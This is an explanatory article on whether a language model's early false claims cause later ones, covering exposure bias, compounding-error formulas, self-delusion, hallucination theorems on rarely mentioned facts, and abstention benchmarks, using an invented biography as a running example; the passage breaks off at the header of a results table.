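# Do early errors make a language model drift further from the truth? Rare facts and self-conditioned generation

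## The hypothesis and its rival explanations

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A chatbot's answer is a continuation of the user's question. Such answers are fluent and often correct, but they also contain false statements in the same tone as the true ones. Researchers suspect that some of these falsehoods result from earlier ones. Once the model has made up a detail, that detail is part of the text it continues, so later sentences may be written to agree with it. If so, the problem should be worst for subjects that the training data barely cover, because the model is most likely to make up details about them.

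### How a model generates text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate token-by-token generation with the opening "So long and thanks for". In their figure, the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it appends the token and runs the network again on the longer text, and the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The prefix is the prompt plus the model's output so far. Self-conditioning is the effect of that output, including any errors, on what the model writes next.

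A token with a probability of 0.15 comes up about one time in seven. Once it is in the prefix, the text doesn't show how doubtful the choice was, though the network's internal states may. Jurafsky and Martin describe two ways developers can favour more likely tokens. A low temperature shifts probability towards the top candidates, and greedy decoding always takes the top one, but neither method helps when the top candidate is false.

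Ordinary generation also cannot delete text. A model can write a correction later, but the false words stay in the prefix beside the correction. Beam search, which works well in translation, is a partial exception because it keeps several candidate texts and drops the weaker ones. During training, the network always receives the correct preceding text, whatever it would have predicted. This mismatch between training and generation is called exposure bias.

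A model's false statements are usually called hallucinations, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible falsehoods. In its opening example, a model asked three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday gave three different dates, all plausible but wrong. To count hallucinations in a long answer, researchers split it into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each one. Many papers call these claims "atomic facts". *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures factual precision, the percentage of an answer's claims that sources support. An answer with 20 claims, 17 of them supported, has a precision of 85%. The procedure looks for support in a Wikipedia page and then in a Google search, and counts a claim as an error if it finds none in either. A true claim about an obscure person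 therefore counts as an error if it appears nowhere online.

### An invented biography

Ilse Varnholt is a person invented for this example. Suppose that she was a land surveyor in a provincial Austrian town and that two or three documents in a model's training data mention her. Facts that appear this rarely in the training data are called tail knowledge. A user asks the model for her biography.

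The model begins "Ilse Varnholt was an Austrian". It has little to go on, so its probabilities for the next word are spread over many professions, and it samples "botanist". Botanists work at universities and botanical gardens, so the model writes that she spent her career at the botanical garden in Graz. Biographies of scientists often mention an honour, so it then adds a medal for her work on alpine mosses. Each step is a sensible continuation of the text before it. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) gives nearly the same example, in which a model writes "doctor" for a historical figure who was a lawyer and then writes a wholly fabricated narrative.

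Now suppose that the answer also gives her birth year as 1911 when it was 1913. If the answer later states her age at death, the age will be off by two years, but the error doesn't change how likely the employer and the medal are. A wrong profession therefore implies far more errors than a wrong date does.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search for material and write reports from it, explicitly links an earlier false claim to a later one if the later claim is supported by or derived from the earlier. It finds these links partly by testing whether one statement follows from another (entailment). The links in the Varnholt biography are looser. Calling someone a botanist makes a job at a botanical garden a likely next claim but does not entail it. Either sort of link shows only that two false claims fit together, not that the model would have got the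 second one right without the first.

An early error could also lead to later ones without implying them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more general route, in which any error moves the prefix away from the kind of text the model was trained on and makes its predictions less reliable. Even the wrong birth year could cause later errors this way. The two routes call for different experiments. Zhao and colleagues illustrate a planted error, a false statement that experimenters insert into the prefix to see its effects, by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. This is a fair test of whether falsehood in itself makes later text less accurate, but a poor test of implication, such as the effects of a wrong profession.

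### Five claims in one hypothesis

The claim that early errors make a model drift from the truth combines at least five propositions, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

1. The first error in an answer tends to fall where the model's knowledge is thin.
2. Errors are more frequent after an error than after a correct claim.
3. The earlier error causes some of the later ones: had the model written a correct claim at that point, fewer errors would have followed.
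4. The effect accumulates over the length of the answer instead of fading after a sentence or two.
5. The effect is stronger for tail knowledge than for well-documented subjects.

The step from more errors after an error to errors caused by an error is the hardest. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* puts the hypothesis into a formula. Let $E_t$ stand for the event that the model writes a wrong token at step $t$, and let $t_0$ be the step of the early error. In this shorthand the formula reads:

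$$P(E_t \mid E_{t_0}) \ge P(E_t) + \Delta_{\text{shift}}(t-t_0)$$

The formula means that, given an error at $t_0$, the probability of an error at a later step exceeds its ordinary level by at least $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$, which depends on the distance between the two steps. The paper's reasoning around the formula is causal, but the formula only describes a conditional probability, so it would also hold if the early error were just a sign that the subject is difficult. Whether errors accumulate depends on how $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$ changes with distance. An early error in a long answer is serious when $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$ grows, but when it shrinks to zero within a few claims, the answer recovers even if early errors cause later ones.

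The claim that an early error causes later ones is also ambiguous, because the early error could affect what the later errors are or how many there are. In the Varnholt case, if "botanist" is replaced with "schoolteacher", which is also false, the botanical garden disappears and the model will probably invent a school instead. The word "botanist" therefore determined which employer the model invented, but the answer contains one false employer either way. The hypothesis of drift requires early errors to increase the number of later errors.

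The claim that models make more first errors about obscure subjects is separate from the claim that each of those errors does more damage. The second claim is plausible. If a model gives the wrong profession in a biography of Einstein, the mass of training text linking him to physics may make the next sentence more accurate. For Varnholt, the model has almost nothing to draw on except the prefix, which now contains the error. But the usual measure, relative risk, can hide this difference. It is the probability of an error after an error divided by the probability of an error after a correct claim. If 10% of claims after a correct claim are false, the risk can triple, but if 60% are already false, it cannot even double. A study could therefore find a lower relative risk for obscure people even if an error adds as many percentage points for them as for famous people, or more.

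The hypothesis is broader than hallucination snowballing. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) uses that term for cases in which a model defends an early error with further false claims that it can recognise as false when asked separately. The hypothesis also covers errors the model can't recognise, such as a mistake about Varnholt's employer when the model has never had any information about it.

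### Three rivals

Suppose someone checks a thousand long answers and finds that errors are more common in the second half of an answer than in the first, and more common after another error than after a correct claim. Self-conditioning would produce both patterns, but so would combinations of three other explanations, none of which requires one error to cause another.

One rival explanation is that some subjects are hard throughout. Suppose half of all answers concern easy subjects, where 5% of claims are false, and half concern hard ones, where 40% are, and that within an answer every claim is independent of the others. Of 1,000 claims, 500 on each kind of subject, 25 are false on easy subjects and 200 on hard ones. Because most false claims come from hard subjects, the claim after a false one is false 36% of the time, compared with 19% after a correct one. The relative risk is about 1.9,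 even though no error in this example causes another.

Economists faced this problem in employment data. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, either because unemployment harms their prospects or because they differed from the start. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) calls the first true state dependence and the second spurious state dependence, and explains them with urns. Here, each answer is an urn and each red ball drawn is an error. If the urns differ in their share of red balls and every ball goes back after the draw, past red draws predict future ones only because they indicate which urn is being used. If all urns start out alike and each red draw adds more red balls, past draws change future ones. In a further urn scheme, someone swaps some of the balls at random after each draw, whatever its colour. Recent draws then predict the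 next one better than older draws do, even though no draw influences another. An answer behaves like this urn when it passes through a difficult stretch, such as the subject's childhood, and comes out again. Errors cluster at short range and the clustering fades, which is the same pattern a weak, short-lived causal effect would produce.

Heckman warned that a regression pooling data from many people will overstate the effect of the past unless each person has a separate baseline. The warning also applies to pooling answers on many subjects without a separate baseline for each subject.

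Zhao and colleagues contrast error propagation with facts exhaustion, in which a model runs out of facts it knows well. A model asked for a short biography can use only the facts it has learned most reliably. If asked for five times as many words about the same person, it uses up those facts and has to fill the space with less certain details. Quality then declines as the text goes on, even if every earlier sentence is true. The decline should depend on how much the model has already written about one topic, so quality should improve when it moves to a new one.

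The remaining rival explanation is the length of the context. A longer prefix gives the network more text to take into account at every step, and Zhao and colleagues list this as a possible cause of decline in its own right. If length is the cause, a change of topic should not help, and a prefix padded with true but unrelated sentences should do as much harm as an equally long prefix on the subject itself. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) points out that in ordinary output, length varies together with the correctness of the prefix. This makes it hard to separate the effects of length and errors by observation alone.

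### What planting and repairing can decide

An economist cannot rerun someone's working life with one spell of unemployment removed, but an experimenter can easily do the equivalent with a language model by changing one claim, keeping the prompt and the rest of the prefix the same, and letting the model continue. Amit and colleagues do this in both directions, corrupting correct items in the model's own answer and fixing incorrect ones. The table lists, for each explanation, the results to expect if it were the only one at work.

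| Explanation | Where errors fall | How errors cluster | Effect of planting or repairing an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioning | More often after the first error, wherever that comes | Errors follow errors, even among answers on the same subject | Planting adds later errors; repairing removes some |
| Subject hard throughout | At the same rate from start to end of an answer | Errors follow errors across subjects, but not among answers on one subject | None |
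| Facts exhaustion | Increasingly often as an answer stays on one topic; less often after a change of topic | Errors crowd together late in a topic, with no further link between neighbours | None |
| Length of context | Increasingly often as the prefix grows, whatever the topic | Errors crowd together late in the answer, with no further link between neighbours | None, if the prefix keeps its length |

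Only the last column clearly separates self-conditioning from all the other explanations, so experiments carry more weight here than counts of errors in finished answers. Even a successful repair needs careful interpretation. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) replace the first wrong fact in an answer with the correct one and add two controls. In the first, they insert a different wrong fact. If later errors also become rarer after this change, the truth of the inserted fact cannot be the reason; perhaps any substitution disrupts the account the model had begun to generate. In the second, they give the model the original question again without its earlier answer, to test whether it could have produced the correct fact at all.

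The second control matters a great deal for Varnholt. If an experimenter changes "botanist" to "land surveyor" in the prefix, the model will no longer mention the moss medal. But it now has to name a surveyor's employer. The name of the right office never appeared in its training data, and the model can't work it out from the correct profession.

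## What theory says about compounding error

Even if an experiment proved that one false claim causes others, the errors might stop within a sentence or grow until nothing in the answer is true. Simple probability models can produce either result, depending on what they assume about the text after an error. The best-known argument about long answers concerns only the text before the first error, although people often cite it as an argument about drift.

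### One wrong token in a hundred

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted a short argument that models which generate text token by token cannot be made reliable. A Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "autoregressive LLMs always err"), reproduces it. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

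$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$, this is about 37% at $n = 100$ tokens and below 1% at $n = 500$. LeCun accepted that training can reduce $e$ but held that it cannot eliminate the problem. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still calling such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$. If $p = 1-e$ is the accuracy of a single step, the answer is

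$$H_s = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

The horizon, meaning the task length that a model completes 50% of the time, is 69 steps at a step accuracy of 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. LeCun used this arithmetic to argue that long outputs must fail, whereas Sinha and colleagues use it to argue that small gains in step accuracy let models complete much longer tasks.

Both uses assume that every step has the same chance of error whatever came before it, and that the model never repairs an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet the assumptions.

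The argument assumes that errors are independent, which rules out self-conditioning: a token after an error is exactly as likely to be wrong as a token after a correct one. The chance of an error-free answer still shrinks exponentially with length. Suppose biographies contain 100 claims each, and every claim has an independent 1% chance of being false. About 63% of the biographies will contain at least one error, yet on average 99% of the claims will be true, and the last ten will be as accurate as the first ten. A shortage of error-free long answers is therefore not evidence of drift.

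Evidence that errors aren't independent doesn't necessarily show drift. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models complete a repetitive task without a mistake as the task gets longer. For all 19 combinations of model and task, success fell faster than the independent-error formula predicts. The paper concludes that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. But an attempt counts as a success only if every step is right, so the success rate depends only on how often a model makes a mistake when all its earlier steps were correct. Earlier errors therefore can't explain the faster decline, and the length of the task is a more likely cause.

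A single error rate for all tokens is also unrealistic. In the sentence about Ilse Varnholt, "was an" carries almost no risk and "botanist" carries a great deal. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore divides an answer into $k$ key tokens with a high error rate and $n-k$ others with a much lower one, which gives

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Suppose a 100-token answer has five key tokens with a 10% error rate, and the rest have a 0.1% error rate. The answer has no errors 54% of the time, almost the same as if every token had the average rate. If the answer grows to 1,000 tokens with no more key ones, its chance of having no errors is 22%, whereas applying the short answer's average rate to every token would give 0.3%. How quickly that chance falls as answers get longer therefore depends on how many risky choices the added text contains. A list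 of obscure people's birthdays, for example, adds one with nearly every entry.

### Learning from an expert who rarely errs

Errors might not be independent because a model trained only on human text gets no practice at continuing its own mistakes, a problem called exposure bias. Robotics researchers had already studied the same problem in imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. If a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, the recordings show the car in the middle of the road, so the program has no examples of what to do once it drifts towards the verge.

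Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the loss from compounding errors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert encounters, and $T$ the number of steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the learner would make about $T\varepsilon$ of them. But in the worst case, a single mistake spoils all the remaining steps. There are $T$ chances to make that first mistake and up to $T$ steps to lose after it, so the bound on the extra loss is $T^2\varepsilon$.

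A follow-up paper, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), cites an example by Matti Kääriäinen that reaches this quadratic growth. Its formula fits a learner that has to copy its previous output and slips with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. After one slip, every faithful copy is wrong until another slip restores the right value. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the expected number of mistakes is 0.5 in 10 steps and 1.9 in 20, almost four times as many for twice the length. But it only doubles between 1,000 steps and 2,000, from about 475 to 975. The growth is quadratic early on, while the error rate is rising, and becomes linear once the rate levels off at 50%.

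Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ doesn't grow with $T$, and the loss grows only in proportion to length. But $\varepsilon$ must now be the error rate in the situations that the learner itself brings about. Their training method, DAgger, is designed to make that rate low. It lets the learner act, records what the expert would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds these examples to the training data and trains again.

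Training a language model only to predict the next token of human text corresponds to learning from the expert's recordings alone, so the quadratic bound applies. But this bound is a worst case. Errors do not necessarily pile up, and a model that recovers from them easily may stay close to $T\varepsilon$.

### When a guess becomes evidence

In the driving example, an error leads somewhere unfamiliar, but after the error "botanist" in Varnholt's biography, the prefix still looks like the beginning of thousands of genuine biographies. The model continues it competently. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why competent continuation can itself be the problem.

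Their example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens holds the prize. Now the model has to choose without any information about the prize. It picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, though the chance is one half. The prize's location determined the expert's choice but had no influence on the model's, so only the expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion. If $\theta$ is the location and $a$ the choice of box, a model should use

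$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta)$$

instead of $P(\theta \mid a)$. The notation $do(a)$ marks a choice that the model made itself and that therefore carries no information about $\theta$.

A human biographer writes "botanist" because the subject was one, so in training text the word is good evidence about the person's employer and medals. When a model samples the same word at random from its own probabilities, the word isn't evidence of anything about the person, but the network processes it in the same way.

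Self-delusion does no harm if the context already shows where the prize is, which suggests why well-documented subjects might be safer. Suppose that human authors call a botanist a botanist 99% of the time and mistakenly use the word for one in a thousand other people. Suppose also that, before the word appears, the probability that the subject is a botanist is 10% for Varnholt and one in a million for Einstein. By Bayes' rule, the word raises that probability to 99% for Varnholt but only 0.1% for Einstein.

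Self-delusion does not necessarily make answers less accurate on average. Imagine 100 people like Varnholt, each equally likely to have had any of ten professions, and four further claims about each person that depend on the profession. On average, a model that builds on its first guess gets all four claims right for ten people and all four wrong for ninety, so 40 of the 400 claims are correct. A model that guesses the profession afresh for every claim is right one time in ten, which also gives 40 correct claims, but its errors are scattered and its biographies are incoherent. Building on a guess clusters errors without adding to them, as long as the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Correcting the first guess would still prevent many errors, so an experiment can find that the guess has a strong causal effect on later errors even where self-conditioning has not lowered overall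 precision.

### A chain with two states

A small model shows how far an effect from one claim to the next can carry an answer. Let $a$ be the probability of an error after a correct claim and $b$ the probability of an error after an error. Assume that only the preceding claim matters and that $a$ and $b$ stay constant. If $x_t$ is the probability that claim $t$ is false, then

$$x_{t+1} = a(1-x_t) + b\,x_t = a + (b-a)\,x_t$$

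The error rate stops changing when $x_{t+1} = x_t$, and solving for that value gives the long-run rate:

$$x^* = \frac{a}{1-b+a}$$

To find the effect of a single error, compare two answers that are identical except that one contains a planted error at claim $t$. The next claim is false with probability $b$ in that answer and $a$ in the other, a gap of $b-a$. By the equation above, each further claim multiplies the gap by $b-a$ again, so after $k$ claims it is $(b-a)^k$. Adding up the gaps over a long answer gives the number of extra errors that one error causes:

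$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(b-a)^k = \frac{b-a}{1-(b-a)}$$

The sum is finite unless $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Some invented values show the range of outcomes:

| $a$ | $b$ | Long-run error rate | Gap after five claims | Extra errors per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 12.5% | 0.03 points | 0.25 |
| 10% | 80% | 33% | 17 points | 2.3 |
| 1% | 99% | 50% | 90 points | 49 |
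| 10% | 100% | 100% | 59 points | 9 |

With $b$ at 30%, an error triples the risk for the next claim, but it causes only a quarter of an extra error on average, because its effect shrinks with each later claim. The overall error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. The row with 1% and 99% is Kääriäinen's copying learner. The bottom row is the only one where all claims eventually become false, because the model never recovers from an error. Even there, one error causes only nine others on average, because without it the model would soon have made a different error and never recovered from that one.

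*Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of multi-step reasoning, derives the same limit in a different way. If a model errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and returns to a correct state with probability at most $c$, its chance of being right after many steps tends to at most $c/(c+\epsilon)$. This bound equals $1-x^*$ when $\epsilon = a$ and $c = 1-b$. The paper presents the result as a limit on what models can do, but the result also implies that a model's accuracy need not fall to zero if the model can recover from errors.

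The chain has two weaknesses when applied to factual text. First, $a$ and $b$ must be causal. Using the 36% and 19% from the earlier mixture of easy and hard subjects would make errors appear to influence later claims when they don't. Second, the risk of error in the chain depends only on the last claim. In Varnholt's biography, a correct sentence about her home town would reset the risk to $a$, even though "botanist" is still in the prefix and can still lead the model to give her a medal for work on mosses.

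### If old errors never lose their weight

The opposite extreme is a model in which every past error counts for ever. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, write one down in an appendix. Let $q$ be the error probability after a fully correct prefix and $q_t$ the probability at step $t$. Every earlier step adds to the risk in proportion to its own chance of having gone wrong:

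$$q_t = q + c\sum_{j<t} q_j$$

Subtracting this equation from the one for the next step leaves $q_{t+1} - q_t = c\,q_t$. The risk therefore grows by the factor $1+c$ at every step:

$$q_t = q(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $q = 5\%$ and $c = 0.1$, the risk is 12% at the tenth claim and 31% at the twentieth. It passes 100% at the thirty-third, so the formula can hold only for a limited number of claims. Liu and colleagues state this limit and call the recurrence a qualitative approximation. They did not fit $q$ or $c$ to data, and their experiments cannot test the recurrence because they do not measure errors at individual steps. They also point out that real models may give less weight to distant parts of a long context, which would reduce the effect of old errors.

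A two-state chain with the same starting risk and immediate effect as the persistent model, $a = 5\%$ and $b = 15\%$, levels off at an error rate of 5.6%. The two models give identical error rates at the second claim and differ by half a percentage point at the third. An experiment that measures only the sentence after a planted error therefore cannot tell them apart. Measuring ten claims later would easily distinguish them, because the planted error's effect on the error rate would have vanished in the chain but grown to about 24 percentage points in the persistent model.

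*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that the mismatch between the model's own prefixes and human ones grows with the length of the output, and that the model has no mechanism to correct the drift. The paper doesn't test this. Its formula also can't be right as it stands, because it adds $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$ to a probability. The paper defines $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$ as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that has no upper limit, so the sum can exceed one.

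### Early tests on small models

Researchers tested for accumulating errors in much smaller models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reasoned that if a model's own prefixes harm its output, giving it a human-written prefix should help. They trained a 16-layer network on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 more tokens that came from either the real article or the model itself. The model then wrote the next 20 tokens.

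The human prefix improved BLEU, a score that counts short word sequences shared with real text, and several similar scores by only around 1% or less, and longer prefixes didn't increase the gain much. He et al. also wanted to compare the model's probabilities with the true ones, which nobody knows for human language, so they trained a smaller network on text generated by another network, whose probabilities were therefore the true ones. The smaller network's predictions were only 1% to 3% further from the truth after its own prefixes, and this gap didn't trend upward with longer prefixes either. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in how well the continuation fitted the text before it.

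Replacing 30% of the tokens in a human prefix with random ones lowered quality by about 10%. But when the model continued from a prefix of shuffled words, the damage faded as the new text got longer. He et al. concluded that the model can recover by itself and that exposure bias might be overestimated.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They gave the smallest GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens and had it continue each one until the text was up to 512 tokens long. As a stand-in for the truth, they used the probabilities of a GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia. They measured how far the two models' predictions diverged at each position, then compared the total on the first model's own text with the total on human text. If errors didn't accumulate, the totals would be equal.

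With ordinary sampling, the total was 39% higher on GPT-2's own text. It was 61% higher with greedy decoding and 70% higher with beam search, while raising the temperature to 1.2 reduced the excess to 25%. The decoding method doesn't affect the predictions on human text, so these differences must come from the prefixes each method produces. The excess also grew almost in proportion to length. Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total as near-quadratic, in line with the imitation-learning bound, but the effect was far smaller than the worst case. Over 512 steps, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 512 times $T\varepsilon$, and the largest ratio they found was 1.7.

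Length explains part of the disagreement. If the excess under ordinary sampling rises linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, it is only about 5% at 60 tokens, where most of He and colleagues' tests ended. They also tried prefixes of 80 and 100 tokens, but nothing near 512. The studies also use different measures. BLEU can stay the same while a model's probabilities get worse, because it only measures how many of the output's phrases match reference text.

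Arora and colleagues' measure also has a weakness, because the reference model must assign probabilities to text unlike anything in its training data, and those probabilities may be poor too. Some of the excess is also repetition rather than factual error. For example, under greedy decoding, GPT-2 repeatedly wrote that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December. Such loops are rarer with random sampling, which was He and colleagues' main method.

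Neither team counted false claims. He and colleagues print a passage that the model wrote after 100 tokens of its own text, continuing an article on Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer. In the passage, Headlam flies Mitsubishi Zeros, the Japanese fighter planes of the Second World War. The team saw no noticeable difference in quality between samples that followed the model's own text and samples that followed the real article.

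## Why first errors are common among rarely mentioned facts

A model that has read nothing about Ilse Varnholt can guess from her country that she spoke German, but it can't guess her birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that some models must produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts like this, even if every sentence in the training data is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the theorem to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". Both results concern base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through post-training, the stage in which developers turn them into chatbots.

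### Counting birthdays that appear once

Suppose the training data contain ten birthday statements. Five give Einstein's birthday, two give a minor politician's, and the other three each give a different obscure person's. The singleton rate is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once divided by the total number of statements, or 3/10 here.

This rate estimates how much the training data leave out. Suppose we remove one of the ten statements at random. The other nine omit that person's birthday only if the person is one of the three obscure ones, which happens 30% of the time. By the same reasoning, a new birthday question from the same source will concern someone missing from the data roughly 30% of the time. This method, which goes back to Alan Turing, gives a poor estimate from ten statements but a good one from millions.

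The model may have memorised the three birthdays that it saw once. The errors in the theorem come from people whose birthdays it never saw, for whom a guess is right one time in 365. If $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate and $N$ the number of training examples, the model's error rate satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

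Here $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with $N$ allows for chance, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

If the singleton rate is 20%, a perfectly calibrated model ($\delta = 0$) with 100 million training examples must get at least 18.0% of birthday questions wrong. With one million examples, the bound falls to 7.7%, and with 10,000 the right-hand side is negative, so the bound gives no information. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also proves that the bound could not be much higher, because with 100 million examples some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1%.

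Kalai and Vempala reached a similar limit in 2023 with an algorithm that memorises every fact in the training data and makes up others at random. The algorithm is useless as a chatbot, but it shows that statistics alone don't make errors unavoidable on facts that appear in the data even once. When real models get such facts wrong, there must be another cause.

### What the theorem leaves out

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this through $\delta$. This term is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all answers it rates above a certain threshold and how often those answers occur in real text. A model that always abstains gives all its probability to a reply that is rare in real text, so its $\delta$ is large and the bound no longer requires any errors. Training on next-token prediction pushes $\delta$ towards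 zero, which is why the theorem applies to base models, but post-training can raise it again. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, giving the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know".

*Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions readers can draw from the 2023 theorem: that a calibrated model must make some errors, and that its error rate roughly equals the share of facts missing from its data. It also points out that, without an extra assumption about how probable the facts are, the theorem's margin of error grows with the training corpus until the bound no longer constrains the error rate. The margin in the 2025 version shrinks as the data grow, but that version assumes all possible answers to a question are equally likely in advance.

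The theorem also assumes that the answer to one question tells you nothing about the answer to another. This is nearly true of birthdays, but Varnholt's employer depends on her profession. The theorem can therefore explain why a model invents her profession, but not how that invention affects the rest of the biography. It counts a long answer as one error whether the answer contains one false claim or twenty. It would also hold for a model that produced whole answers at once instead of token by token. It therefore supports the idea that first errors come from gaps in knowledge, but it doesn't support self-conditioning.

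### Facts that models store but fail to recall

In experiments on earlier models, accuracy declined gradually as facts became rarer, rather than dropping sharply between seen and unseen facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) found that accuracy rose with the number of training documents relevant to a question. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) found that accuracy on a question set called PopQA rose with the popularity of the person or thing in question. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) introduced a method for checking biographies claim by claim, and found lower factual precision for rarer subjects and for claims later in a biography.

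Newer models are still less accurate on obscure subjects. *CommonWhy* (2026) tests whether models can explain events that involve particular people, places or things, and divides these subjects into well-known and obscure halves by the number of entries about them in the Wikidata database. Every model was less accurate on the obscure half. Even answers that reached the right conclusion contained false supporting details, and this problem was also worse for obscure subjects.

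Researchers usually took the slope as a sign that models lack the capacity to store rare facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the fact appears, about 100 words on average, and asked it to supply the missing name, date or place. They then asked four questions about the fact without the article, two for the missing item and two in the reverse direction. For example, a model might have to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as known if the model answered all four questions correctly more than half the time.

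The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the least visited and most visited fifths of pages. The recall percentages count only facts the model had stored.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Without thinking, the model could correctly state about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones (the product of the first two rows). Most of this difference comes from recall rather than storage. Storage was a larger problem for small models. The one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion version.

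A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two versions of the article test, but as known only if it passes all four questions. This difference in strictness exaggerates the gap between storage and recall. It doesn't explain why recall is so much worse for rare facts than for popular ones, since the same questions applied to both. However, Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other texts. Varnholt has no Wikipedia page, so storage may still be the main obstacle for someone like her.

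The storage test also bears on self-conditioning. Models often produced a rare fact after a true passage about the subject but not after a bare question. If the true passage helped because it resembled the original article, an invented detail in a biography could make the prefix resemble that article less, and the model might then get wrong a fact that it had stored. Calderon and colleagues did not test false passages, so this is only a possibility.

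### Whether models answer or abstain

Missing knowledge leads to a false claim only if the model answers anyway. Calderon and colleagues excluded refusals from their scores, and their prompts asked only for an answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, measured abstention directly. Models answered 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering without search tools. The prompt told each model to answer only if it was confident and explained that abstaining was better than being wrong.

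Their accuracy figure is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Their hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that it does not answer correctly:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

where $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partly correct ones and $a$ the number of abstentions. The Omniscience Index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones.

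The table combines the launch results of November 2025 with later ones. The April 2026 index scores come from Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, and the hallucination rates for the same models come from bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1's scores come from a later edition of the Artificial Analysis list, which includes Google's Gemini 4 models. Each source gives only some of the quantities and the rest are calculated from those, so rows may not add up to exactly 100%.

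| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
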